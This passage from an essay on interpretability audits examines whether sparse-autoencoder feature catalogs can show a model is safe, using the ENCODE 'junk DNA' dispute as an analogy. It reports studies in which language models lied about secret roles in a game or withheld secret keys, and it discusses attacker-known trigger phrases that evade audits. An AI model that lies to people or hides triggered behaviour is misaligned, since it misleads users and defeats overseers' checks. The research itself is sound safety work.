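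The weekday circle now looks like less of a problem for catalogs. In the 2024 update, Anthropic suggested testing whether a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would mean the circle is probably continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran experiments of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Pushing the activation around the circle toward the next day had almost no effect on the departure time the model predicted for a train.

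Gupta and colleagues also moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. In almost 33,000 excerpts of web text, the activations clustered around the seven days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a ring. A catalog could list these states as seven entries, but it would leave out their order, which matters for calendar arithmetic. Other curved features, such as those for numbers or places, would need separate tests.

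### When true features shrink or vanish

A dictionary can also have the right directions and still identify the wrong features. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mathematically analyzed a simplified autoencoder with no sparsity penalty and the same weights for encoding and decoding. They assumed that overlapping features form opposing pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Under these assumptions, the true directions minimize reconstruction error, but the latent values can still be wrong.

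In their first example, an activation has two numbers and the model has three features. Feature A lies along the first dimension, while B and C point in opposite directions along the second. If their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, B and C mostly cancel, and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it puts B at a fifth of its true strength, misses C, and wrongly makes A the strongest. The reconstruction is still perfect, so an auditor couldn't detect these mistakes from the reconstruction error.

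How much this matters for safety is debatable, because the model has lost the same information. Its later layers receive only (0.5, 0.2), whether a weak B was active alone or a strong C canceled a strong B.

The second example is more worrying. It uses the same triangle of directions as the toy dictionary described earlier, and the encoder fails in the same way. The true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation, so the activation still contains evidence of the second feature, and later layers could use that evidence.

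Cui and colleagues proved that these problems disappear when features are so sparse that two are almost never active together. The best autoencoder then recovers every feature correctly, and no other solution is as good if it has exactly as many latents as there are features. Real activations are not that sparse, since the Sonnet dictionaries used up to 300 latents on an average token. But directions in a large model may overlap much less than the sides of a triangle do, which would make shrinking milder. The theorems show how a feature can go missing, but not how often this happens in real models.

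They also propose giving less weight in training to the dimensions where many features overlap. This made latents easier to interpret in their experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will recover every feature.

### What silence can prove

Suppose the catalog does have an entry for the danger, but the corresponding latent never activates when the auditor runs the model on a large sample of text. This seems to support an absence claim, and a short calculation shows how strongly.

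If the latent activates on each token with probability p, and tokens are independent, the chance of seeing no activation in n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the silence at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the answer is:

p ≈ 3/n

A latent that never activates in a test of a billion tokens could still have an activation rate of up to three per billion. At that rate, it would activate about 30,000 times if the model processed ten trillion tokens in use.

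| Tokens sampled with no activation | Upper bound on the rate (95%) | Activations still possible in ten trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 3,000,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 30,000 |
| 30 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 |

To lower the bound to one activation, the auditor would have to sample three times as much text as the model will ever process in use.

The first row is the test that Templeton and colleagues used to identify dead latents. It would label a latent that activates once in ten billion tokens as dead 99.9% of the time. Some of the 65% of latents that looked dead in the largest dictionary may therefore be rare rather than useless, and an auditor who discarded them could lose the entries that matter.

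Even these bounds are optimistic. Tokens from the same document resemble each other, so a billion tokens provide less evidence than a billion independent observations would. The latent may also miss some cases of the danger. If it activates on only 60% of them, the bound on how often the danger occurs rises from 3/n to 5/n. Nobody knows that percentage for most latents, and it is especially hard to measure for rare concepts. Anthropic had Claude rate 160,000 snippets, about 20 million tokens, for relevance to four concepts, but they included too few references to the Golden Gate Bridge to test the best-known latent.

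The more serious problem is that the calculation holds only if the model receives the same kind of text in use as in the sample. The training sample for the Sonnet dictionaries contained no conversations in the chat format that Sonnet normally handles, so a latent's inactivity there is weak evidence about its behavior in chats. Auditors can reduce this gap by sampling real conversations, but they can't close it when someone chooses the inputs deliberately. A trigger phrase may be absent from a billion sampled tokens because only an attacker knows it, and that attacker can type it as often as they like once the model is in use. The rate then depends on the attacker, so 3/n puts no limit on it, however many more tokens of the same kind are sampled.

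### Coverage of common dangers

Defenders of catalogs can reply that many dangers are common. Lies, flattery and fraud presumably come up in ordinary text far more often than once in 12 million tokens, so by the frequency rule a dictionary the size of Sonnet's largest should have entries for them. Common dangers are also easier to find by sampling. If a model flattered users improperly in one in 10,000 conversations, a sample of a million conversations would contain about 100 cases. In discussing dark matter, Olah similarly said that the rarest features are less important because they seldom come up.

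A partial catalog could still help with a rare trigger by detecting its effects. If a secret phrase makes a model write insecure code, the latent for unsafe code may activate even if the phrase has no latent of its own. That would help with monitoring a deployed model, but in a pre-release audit, someone would first have to find the phrase.

The reply is weaker for content that is rare but harmful. Instructions for making a particular pathogen more transmissible are rare in ordinary text, but a model might do enormous damage by supplying them just once. An auditor worried about this would do better to train a dictionary or a probe on virology texts than to wait for a general dictionary large enough to include the relevant features.

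## What "functional" meant in the ENCODE dispute

Even if a catalog had excellent coverage, an auditor would still have to work out which entries do anything. Geneticists had the same problem with DNA. In 2003 the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) launched the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, or ENCODE, to find every functional element in the human genome. In September 2012 the project's researchers announced that they had assigned biochemical functions to 80% of the genome. Many evolutionary biologists thought the right figure was closer to 10%. Most of them largely accepted the measurements but objected to the word "functional".

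### How ENCODE reached 80%

The human genome has about three billion DNA letters. It contains roughly 20,700 protein-coding genes, but only 1.22% of the letters code for proteins. Some of the rest controls when and where genes are active. Between half and two-thirds of the genome consists of transposable elements, stretches of DNA that spread by copying themselves and have mostly decayed since. The geneticist Susumu Ohno popularized the term "junk DNA" in 1972, and biologists came to use it for DNA that does nothing for the organism.

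ENCODE's researchers looked for signs of activity across the whole genome. They sequenced the RNA that cells copy from their DNA in a process called transcription. They mapped where 119 proteins attach to DNA. Most of these proteins were transcription factors, which turn genes on and off. They also mapped "open" regions, where the DNA is loosely packed, and chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. In all, they had 1,640 data sets covering 147 cell types.

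The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, counted a segment as functional if it encodes a defined product, such as a protein, or "displays a reproducible biochemical signature". One signature in one type of cell was enough. By this rule 80.4% of the genome counted, but the total varies enormously with the signatures one accepts:

| Evidence accepted | Share of the genome |
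|---|---|
| Any ENCODE element | 80.4% |
| RNA copies | 62% |
| Histone marks | 56.1% |
| Everything except RNA and broad histone marks | 44.2% |
| Open regions or protein binding | 19.4% |
| Precise binding sites only | 8.5% |

Under this rule, the total also can only rise as researchers add more cell types. Open regions covered an average of 1.0% of the genome in each of the project's main cell types, 3.9% in all the main types combined, and 15.2% across the whole data set. The consortium reasonably took this as a sign that it was still missing elements, since different cells use different parts of the genome. But the total would also grow if each cell type had a little useless activity in different places. ENCODE's researchers repeated their experiments and discarded signals that did not recur, which removes laboratory error but not useless activity that recurs in the cell every time.

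The consortium acknowledged some of this. Its paper describes many elements that show no sign of natural selection across mammals, and suggests that some matter only in primates while others are probably neutral. NHGRI's press release, *ENCODE data describes function of human genome* (2012), was much less cautious. It said researchers had linked more than 80% of the genome to "a specific biological function", and NHGRI's director, Eric Green, rejected the old view that most of it was junk.

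### What constraint measures

Evolutionary biologists had another way to estimate how much of the genome is functional. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but harmful ones usually disappear because their carriers tend to leave fewer descendants, while those that make no difference may spread by chance. Over millions of years, DNA therefore changes less where its exact sequence matters. Biologists call this evolutionary constraint, and they measure it by lining up the genomes of many species to find stretches with fewer differences than expected.

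*Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) gives a range of 3% to 15% for estimates of the share of the genome under selection. The higher estimates tend to come from methods that allow for sequences that evolve quickly but are still under selection. The ENCODE paper itself cites a range of 3% to 8%, a few paragraphs from its 80% figure. These figures are compatible because the 80% covers DNA with biochemical activity, while the lower range covers DNA in which sequence changes have usually been harmful.

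Some useful DNA may not show constraint, either because it became important only recently or because it is useful just by taking up space. In *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, Graur, Zheng and Azevedo (2015) call the second kind "indifferent DNA", as opposed to "literal DNA", where the order of the letters matters. A spacer between two genes might work equally well with any sequence of the right length, so comparing its letters between species would not reveal its function, though deleting it would. Graur and colleagues cite an experiment in which geneticists removed about 2.4 million letters from mice, which then grew, bred and lived as long as their normal littermates. They conclude that the missing DNA was junk. However, it was less than a thousandth of the mouse genome, and mice in a laboratory might not show a small disadvantage that would appear in the wild.

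### The argument from harmful mutations

Another estimate starts from mutational load, the number of harmful mutations a population can bear. The larger the functional share of the genome, the more often a random mutation will be harmful.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues use a rate of 1.2 mutations per 100 million letters per generation. Each person has two copies of the genome, totaling 6.4 billion letters, so that rate gives about 77 new mutations per person. If 40% of the mutations that land on functional letters are harmful, a genome that was 80% functional would give each person about 25 new harmful mutations, and one that was 10% functional would give about three. Harmful mutations accumulate unless natural selection removes them as fast as they arise. Palazzo and Gregory (2014), in *The Case for Junk DNA*, cite statistical estimates of between 2.1 and 10 harmful mutations per person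 per generation, and infer that at most about 10% of the genome is functional.

In 2017 the evolutionary biologist Dan Graur argued from mutational load that no more than about 15% of the genome can be functional. The argument compares the average person with an imaginary one who has no harmful mutations at all. Fitness here means the number of offspring a person can be expected to leave. Let *f* be the functional share of the genome, *g* the 6.4 billion letters in a person's two copies, and *u* the chance of a harmful mutation at a functional letter, about 5 in a billion. In the version of the calculation that Galeota-Sprung and colleagues give, the imaginary person is fitter than the average one by a factor of

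e^(*fgu*) = e^(32*f*)

Graur took this factor to be the number of children each surviving adult would need to have, and thought historical records supported at most 1.8, or 3.6 per couple. With the values Galeota-Sprung and colleagues use, that maximum would limit *f* to about 2%, well below Graur's own figure.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues object that the imaginary person would never exist. Even if only 5% of the genome were functional, the chance of having no harmful mutations would be about e^(−320). They suggest looking instead at the fittest person likely to occur among a billion, whose advantage over the average is much smaller. It also depends on *s*, the loss of fitness from having a harmful mutation in both copies of the genome:

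| Functional share | Fitness with no harmful mutations, relative to average | Fittest of a billion, *s* = 1% | Fittest of a billion, *s* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.95 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 24 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| 25% | 3,000 | 2.72 | 1.37 |
| 100% | 79 trillion | 7.39 | 1.88 |

If most harmful mutations are mild, even a fully functional genome would not require anyone to be implausibly fit. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues argue that mutational load is therefore unlikely to rule out a mostly functional genome, though they don't claim that the genome is mostly functional. Their argument seems right to me, and it leaves evolutionary constraint as the main evidence against ENCODE's 80% figure.

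### Causal roles and selected effects

Critics had a more basic objection to ENCODE's reasoning. Genes that matter to the organism are transcribed and carry certain histone marks, but it doesn't follow that all DNA with those characteristics matters. Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, call this inference bad logic, and especially risky in a noisy cell, where proteins bump into DNA and sometimes set off transcription by accident. Graur and colleagues compare it to a car hitting a pedestrian. The hood injures the pedestrian and the pedestrian dents the hood, but neither effect is what the hood or the pedestrian is for.

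The dispute rests on an old philosophical question about what a function is. *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology* (Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues, 2014) sets out the two main answers. A part's causal-role function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system that researchers want to explain. Its selected-effect function is the effect for which natural selection kept it. For example, the thumping noise of a heart has a causal role in diagnosis because it helps doctors detect disease, but natural selection kept hearts because they pump blood.

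Certain repeated three-letter DNA sequences cause Huntington's disease, but hardly anyone would call this causal role their function. Doolittle and Brunet suggest asking whether a stretch of DNA has a detectable effect, whether that effect now helps the organism survive and reproduce, and whether past selection for that effect explains why the DNA is there. They argue that ENCODE addressed only the first question. "Junk DNA" had always been a claim about selection, so a survey of biochemical activity could not refute it.

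The 80% figure is arguably not even a valid count of causal roles. To show that a stretch of DNA has a causal role, researchers have to name a capacity, such as a liver cell's ability to make a certain protein, and show that the DNA contributes to it. A histone mark shows only that something happened there. Doolittle and colleagues therefore describe ENCODE's definition as an extremely loose version of the causal-role definition. They also accept that disease research routinely studies causal roles, and suggest that geneticists use "effect" or "activity" rather than "function" until they have evidence of selection.

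### Why does an onion need so much DNA?

T. Ryan Gregory, who studies genome size, had proposed a quick check on claims that most DNA is useful. An onion's genome has about 16 billion letters, five times as many as a human's. Anyone who thinks that most human DNA regulates genes, protects against mutations or holds chromosomes together should be able to explain why an onion needs so much more. The onion is only one example, and Palazzo and Gregory point out that a human has eight times as much DNA as a pufferfish and a fortieth as much as a lungfish.

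Doolittle (2013), in *Is junk DNA bunk?*, imagined an ENCODE study of an animal with a genome much larger than ours. If the study found about as many functional elements as in humans, most of the extra DNA would look like junk. If it found far more, then either the animal is far more complicated than we are, it uses more DNA to do the same work, or ENCODE's definition of "functional" counts many elements that make no difference to the animal.

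John Mattick and Marcel Dinger, two of ENCODE's strongest defenders, replied in *The extent of functionality in the human genome* (2013) that very large genomes result from polyploidy (extra copies of the whole genome) or from varying amounts of transposable elements. Polyploidy can't be the whole answer, because species closely related to the onion differ more than fourfold in genome size without it. Transposable elements do explain much of the variation, but critics accept this and regard most of those elements as junk. Mattick and Dinger's stronger point is that the test doesn't show how much of the human genome is surplus, since humans could have rather little junk even if onions have a great deal.

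### Random DNA as a baseline

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much activity useless DNA would show. In 2013 the computational biologist Sean Eddy proposed finding out by putting a few million letters of random DNA into human cells and repeating ENCODE's measurements on it. He expected the cells to reproducibly transcribe the random DNA, attach proteins to it and mark its histones. The random DNA would serve as a null model, a comparison case that shows what a measurement yields when there is nothing to find.

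Eddy's expectation was plausible because proteins would have many places to bind in a genome even if none of those places had evolved to attract them. Transcription factors typically recognize sequences about ten letters long. With four possible letters in each position, a particular ten-letter sequence should occur by chance about once in a million letters, or nearly 3,000 times in a random genome the size of ours. If a protein tolerates any letter in two of the ten positions, the number rises to about 46,000.

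Michael White and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with controls in 2013. They put thousands of short DNA sequences into mouse retinas, each attached to a gene whose activity they could measure. Sequences from places where a transcription factor called Crx binds in the mouse genome activated the gene strongly. Sequences from stretches that Crx did not bind, though they contained just as many of its recognition sequences, produced no more activity than background. The result counts against treating every recognition sequence as functional, but it moderately supports ENCODE's maps of actual binding. It doesn't show that the bound sequences do anything useful in the eye.

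In 2024, Brendan Camellato and colleagues reported the nearest thing to Eddy's experiment. They took a region of human DNA about 101,000 letters long and reversed the order of the letters, which keeps the overall mix but destroys any genes and control signals. They put the result into yeast and into mouse embryonic stem cells. The yeast transcribed it widely, but the mouse cells did not transcribe it at all and covered it in histone marks associated with inactive DNA. Eddy titled his commentary on the work "Mammalian cells repress random DNA that yeast transcribes".

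Eddy's prediction therefore held in yeast, but not for transcription in these mouse cells. If mammalian cells silence unfamiliar DNA by default, transcription in a human cell is better evidence of function than critics had assumed. But one region in one type of cell can't establish that they do, and much of our DNA consists of old transposable elements that could have picked up stray signals over millions of years. The histone marks also raise a problem for ENCODE, whose survey included marks of inactive DNA. The reversed sequence could therefore have counted as functional under the 2012 rule because the cell had shut it down.

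### The defense of ENCODE

In 2014, Manolis Kellis and other ENCODE researchers responded to the criticism by arguing that geneticists have three kinds of evidence, each with limits. Biochemical evidence shows activity in a particular type of cell, but that activity may have no consequences. Evolutionary evidence shows that changes to the DNA have done harm over long periods, but not in which cells or how. Genetic evidence comes from altering the DNA and observing the result. This is the most direct test, but it can miss effects that are small, appear only in certain conditions, or are compensated for by other DNA. Kellis and colleagues recommended combining all three. Doolittle and Brunet welcomed the new caution, while Doolittle and colleagues complained that the ENCODE researchers still avoided saying what "function" means.

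The philosophers Pierre-Luc Germain, Emanuele Ratti and Federico Boem argued in 2014 that the critics were using the wrong concept of function. They said selection is only a stand-in for the functions that interest medical researchers, and often a poor one. A stretch of DNA that raises the risk of disease in old age may matter a great deal to a doctor even though natural selection has barely acted on it. They read the 80% as a claim that most of the genome takes part in biochemical activity and is likely to have causal roles relevant to medicine. This is a good defense of making the map but a less convincing defense of the number, because ENCODE had not measured how likely each active stretch was to have such a role.

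Mattick and Dinger went further and rejected conservation as the standard. Biologists often estimate how fast DNA changes without selection from ancient transposable elements, which they assume have no function. If some of those elements are functional, they will have changed more slowly than nonfunctional DNA, and the rest of the genome will look less constrained than it is. Mattick and Dinger called this reasoning circular. They added that sequences that control genes can change quickly while doing the same work, so a lack of conservation does not by itself show a lack of function.

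They are right that a lack of conservation doesn't prove a lack of function. The charge of circularity is weaker, because biologists have another baseline, the DNA letters within genes that can change without altering the protein. According to *Genomic indicators of gene function* (Cooper, Rojas López and colleagues, 2026), studies using baselines of both kinds have found that much of the genome evolves as though it were not under selection.

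Mattick and Dinger prefer to rely on transcription, which differs between cell types in ways they consider too precise to be noise. They also point to hundreds of noncoding RNAs that were found to have a biological function when researchers tested them. Precise patterns are some evidence of function, but useless transcription could also differ between cell types, since each type has its own mix of transcription factors. Researchers presumably chose to test the most promising RNAs, so their success rate may not carry over to the others. Palazzo and Gregory note that, apart from a conserved set, most of the longer-lived noncoding RNAs are present at less than one copy per cell.

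### From "functional" to "candidate"

By 2020 ENCODE's researchers had changed their wording. *Perspectives on ENCODE*, a retrospective on the project, describes nearly a million "candidate" regulatory elements in the human genome that "may serve functional roles" in controlling genes. Researchers can use this list to decide where to look, but they still need evidence that a given element does something.

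Cooper and colleagues recently tested which measurements best indicate function. They took up to 1,000 well-established genes of each of three kinds: protein-coding genes, genes for short functional RNAs, and genes for long functional RNAs. They matched each stretch of gene with up to ten stretches of the same length from nearby DNA with no known genes. They compared the two groups on 30 measurements, and on a random number as a check. Each measurement's score is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions, so it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

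| Measurement | Score, ignoring direction |
|---|---|
| Amount of transcription | 0.36 to 0.82 |
| Conservation between species | 0.12 to 0.84 |
| Three selected histone marks | 0.18 to 0.49 |
| Open DNA and DNA methylation (a chemical mark on the DNA itself) | 0.12 to 0.32 |

These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Transcription did best overall, as Mattick and Dinger would expect, and conservation came next. For long RNAs, conservation scored no higher than 0.24, so relying on it alone would miss many of them. But Cooper and colleagues measured the highest level of transcription in any sample, while ENCODE's 62% included every stretch transcribed above a modest threshold. Strong transcription can therefore be a good sign of a gene even if faint transcription is a very weak one.

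Open DNA and methylation scored about as well as simple counts of the letters G and C. Open DNA could still be a useful guide to the switches that control genes, because Cooper and colleagues tested parts of genes, not switches. The results for long RNAs may be too favorable to transcription, since researchers found many of those genes by looking for transcription. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that geneticists should use biochemical and evolutionary evidence together, much as Kellis and colleagues had recommended.

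ENCODE's measurements have remained useful. By September 2012, researchers outside the project had published more than 100 papers using them, and Cooper and colleagues took their data on transcription and histones from ENCODE. Many of the DNA differences associated with disease lie outside protein-coding genes, and the maps gave geneticists a starting point for studying their effects. The claim that 80% of the genome has a specific biological function did not hold up in that form, because the evidence showed activity but not what that activity achieves.

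Geneticists still don't agree on how much of the genome is functional. Estimates based on evolutionary constraint indicate that exact sequence matters in only a minority of the genome, but they vary about fivefold and provide little information about DNA that is useful for its bulk or position. There is also no full baseline for human cells, which would require running all of ENCODE's measurements on millions of letters of random DNA.

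## What shows that a feature does something in the model

ENCODE's researchers measured biochemical activity in DNA and called it function. A reader of a feature catalog can easily make the same mistake, because a latent's label usually comes from the text that activates it, while an auditor wants to know what the latent does in the model. The distinctions ENCODE's critics drew for DNA also apply to latents, with some adjustments.

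### Three readings of a "deception" latent

The label "deception" on a catalog entry could mean that the latent is active when deception is present (activity), or that changing the latent changes whether the model deceives (causal role). It could also mean that training built this part of the model because of an effect it had, which is roughly what selected-effect function means.

A feature's activity is the easiest thing to show. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares latents under instructions to be truthful and instructions to deceive. Among the latents that differed most, one was active almost only under truthful instructions and another, in a later layer, only under deceptive ones. But a latent that is active after an instruction to lie may be responding to the instruction rather than to the lie.

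In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a game they could win by lying about their secret role, but did not instruct them to lie. All 38 models tested lied at least once. The researchers then examined a published dictionary of latents for Google's Gemma 2. Latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies, and only one latent, labeled for secrecy, was reliably active. The other latents may well respond to text that describes deception, as their labels suggest, without responding when the model itself lies. The study was small, with as few as two trials for some models, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

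To show that a latent has a causal role, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behavior changes. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) describes prompts on which a model could either reveal or withhold a secret key. The researchers added or subtracted five times a latent's original activation and recorded the latent as a "deception feature" if the model switched between withholding and revealing the key. They found 112 such latents. However, they counted every failure to reveal the key as deceptive, so a latent that merely made the model change the subject could also qualify. The latents therefore have a causal role in withholding the key, but not necessarily in deceiving people.

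DeLeeuw and colleagues had less success with steering. When they turned more than 100 deception-related latents up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, the model kept lying about its role. The steering tool worked, since turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas. None of the deception latents controlled the lie alone, though they might still have had some role if other parts of the model compensated.

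The selected-effect reading depends on how the model was trained. A model might develop a direction for deception because it helps predict what characters in crime novels will say. If later training rewarded answers that fooled a grader, the same direction might grow stronger because it helps the model mislead people. Telling these histories apart would require saved copies of the model from different stages of training, and evidence that rewarding a particular effect strengthened the direction. The latent's own history doesn't help, because the sparse autoencoder kept the latent to help reconstruct activations, whether or not the model uses it.

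| Reading | Evidence needed | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The latent is active when the model deceives and inactive when it doesn't, on new examples | An alarm |
| Causal role | Changing the latent within its normal range changes whether the model deceives | Explaining and predicting deception |
| Selected effect | Training strengthened the direction because of what it did to the output | Guessing what more training of the same kind would do |

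An audit mostly needs to establish what a feature causes in the model, with evidence from the model's ordinary use. It doesn't need to show that training selected for that effect, since a side effect that training never rewarded can be just as harmful. For an alarm, it is enough to know when a feature is active, but then a catalog may be unnecessary. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that latents from one layer of Gemma 2 27B were generally no better than the raw activations at detecting lies.

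### Why labels mislead

Labels usually come from the examples that activate a latent most strongly, and those examples may not be typical. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four hand-picked latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strong activations fitted the labels very well, but weak ones less so. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and a latent for transit infrastructure is weakly active on instructions about which holes to use for mechanical parts.

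Those ratings measure specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the latent is active. Sensitivity is how reliably the latent is active when the concept is present. Researchers can measure specificity by reading the examples that activate a latent, but to measure sensitivity they also need a fair sample of texts that contain the concept.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write that sample. They gave it 15 excerpts that activate a latent, asked for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, they found 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor quality in the new texts doesn't seem to explain this, because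 human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% for excerpts that did activate it.

Only about 6% of the interpretable latents did this badly, which is fairly encouraging. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the latents they sampled because they were too rare to provide 15 examples or were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, so the larger dictionaries needed for rare concepts may be less reliable on each concept they include.

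A label that correctly describes the inputs that activate a feature may not describe the feature's effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored each latent on how closely it matches the words that activate it and on how well it promotes related words in the output. Few latents scored highly on both. One latent activates on the word "primary", but turning it up moderately had no visible effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school". Another promotes fluent sentences about hair, although this could not be guessed from the words that activate it. Steering worked two to three times as well when Arad and colleagues chose latents by their effect on the output.

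A latent can also affect the model's output without having a clear label. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents whose activating text is hard to interpret. Removing some of them changes the model's uncertainty about the next token much more than removing random latents does.

Researchers have started to use these findings when they label features. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports the best results from descriptions that combine what activates a feature with how the feature affects the output. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tests labels against both. In the output test, a judge model must use a feature's label to distinguish text produced by steering that feature from text produced by steering random ones.

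### Kobe Bryant and the Lakers

An auditor who looks only at the most active latents could miss the ones that produce the answer. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to complete the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To answer "Sacramento", the model has to connect Bryant with the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles with California, and California with its capital.

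"Scaling Monosemanticity" measured how much setting each active latent to zero reduced Sonnet's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", the wrong answer it was most likely to give. The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. These look like the steps of an inference from Kobe Bryant to Sacramento, but most of them would have been hard to find by looking for the most active latents. Ranked by activity across the prompt, the Lakers latent was 70th, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects.

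Testing latents this way takes a separate run of the model for each one. Templeton and colleagues also used attribution, a quick estimate that multiplies a latent's activity by how sensitive the output is to small changes in that activity. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attributions were among the ten with the largest effects.

They checked that these latents weren't just generally related to Bryant by asking the model for his team's biggest rival. The Bryant and Lakers latents again had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as we would expect if the model uses those two to work out the state. Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the latents with the largest effects mostly reflected the wording of the prompt or the output, and no intermediate steps were visible.

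### Random networks and partly random dictionaries

A high average score for labels doesn't show that a dictionary has found anything the model learned. ENCODE's critics wanted its measurements repeated on random DNA, and interpretability researchers have run a similar test on random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, then trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. They had a language model label a sample of latents and tested how well each label identified the tokens that activate its latent.

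In the larger models, random networks scored about as well as trained ones. In a control where each occurrence of a word received new random numbers, the scores fell to about chance. The random networks probably scored well because they still preserve information about which word is in the input. A latent that activates on a single word is easy to label, even if the network has learned nothing about the word's meaning.

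Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. They claim only that good average label scores are not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found learned features, not that the autoencoders fail to find them. Earlier work had also found clearer differences in a one-layer language model and in models trained on chess games.

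In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used artificial data, for which the true features were known. They created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and built each activation from about 20 of them. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

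When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. The other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. The Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65%, and these results show that a dictionary can explain that much variance while missing nearly all the true features. However, real features are not independent random directions, so the recovery rates may not carry over to them.

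Korznikov and colleagues then turned to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary dictionaries with three partly random ones:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
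- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which activations a latent responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and the decoder.

In the paper's summary, the partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, which tests how well a single latent can identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. A successful edit might make the model output that Paris is in Japan while it still outputs that Parisians speak French.

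These figures combine the best results from different baselines. For one design on one layer of Gemma, the full comparison is less even:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across both models, the fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than the partly random ones in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at probing in 21 of the comparisons and at causal editing in 20.

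The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 could point quite strongly toward a real feature. But Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a learned component of only about 0.31, and the causal editing score was still 0.68.

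The causal editing result is a reason for caution about tests that change many latents at once. The method learns which of a dictionary's tens of thousands of latents to swap, so a good score can come from a useful combination even if no single latent matches a feature. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs". Their results don't rule out that many latents in a trained dictionary match real features, but an auditor needs evidence about the latent in question.

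Some latents pass a controlled causal test. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the model's weights to find latents that point toward a coherent group of output words, such as "trust" and "distrust". They removed each one from a prompt where it was active, and compared the effect with that of removing another latent of matching size from the same position. Removing the chosen latent had the larger effect on its associated word in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. This isn't very surprising, since the latents were chosen for pointing toward particular words, but it confirms that the model's output depends on them. In the Gemma models, only about a quarter of latents met the selection criteria.

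### Why steering is weak evidence of normal use

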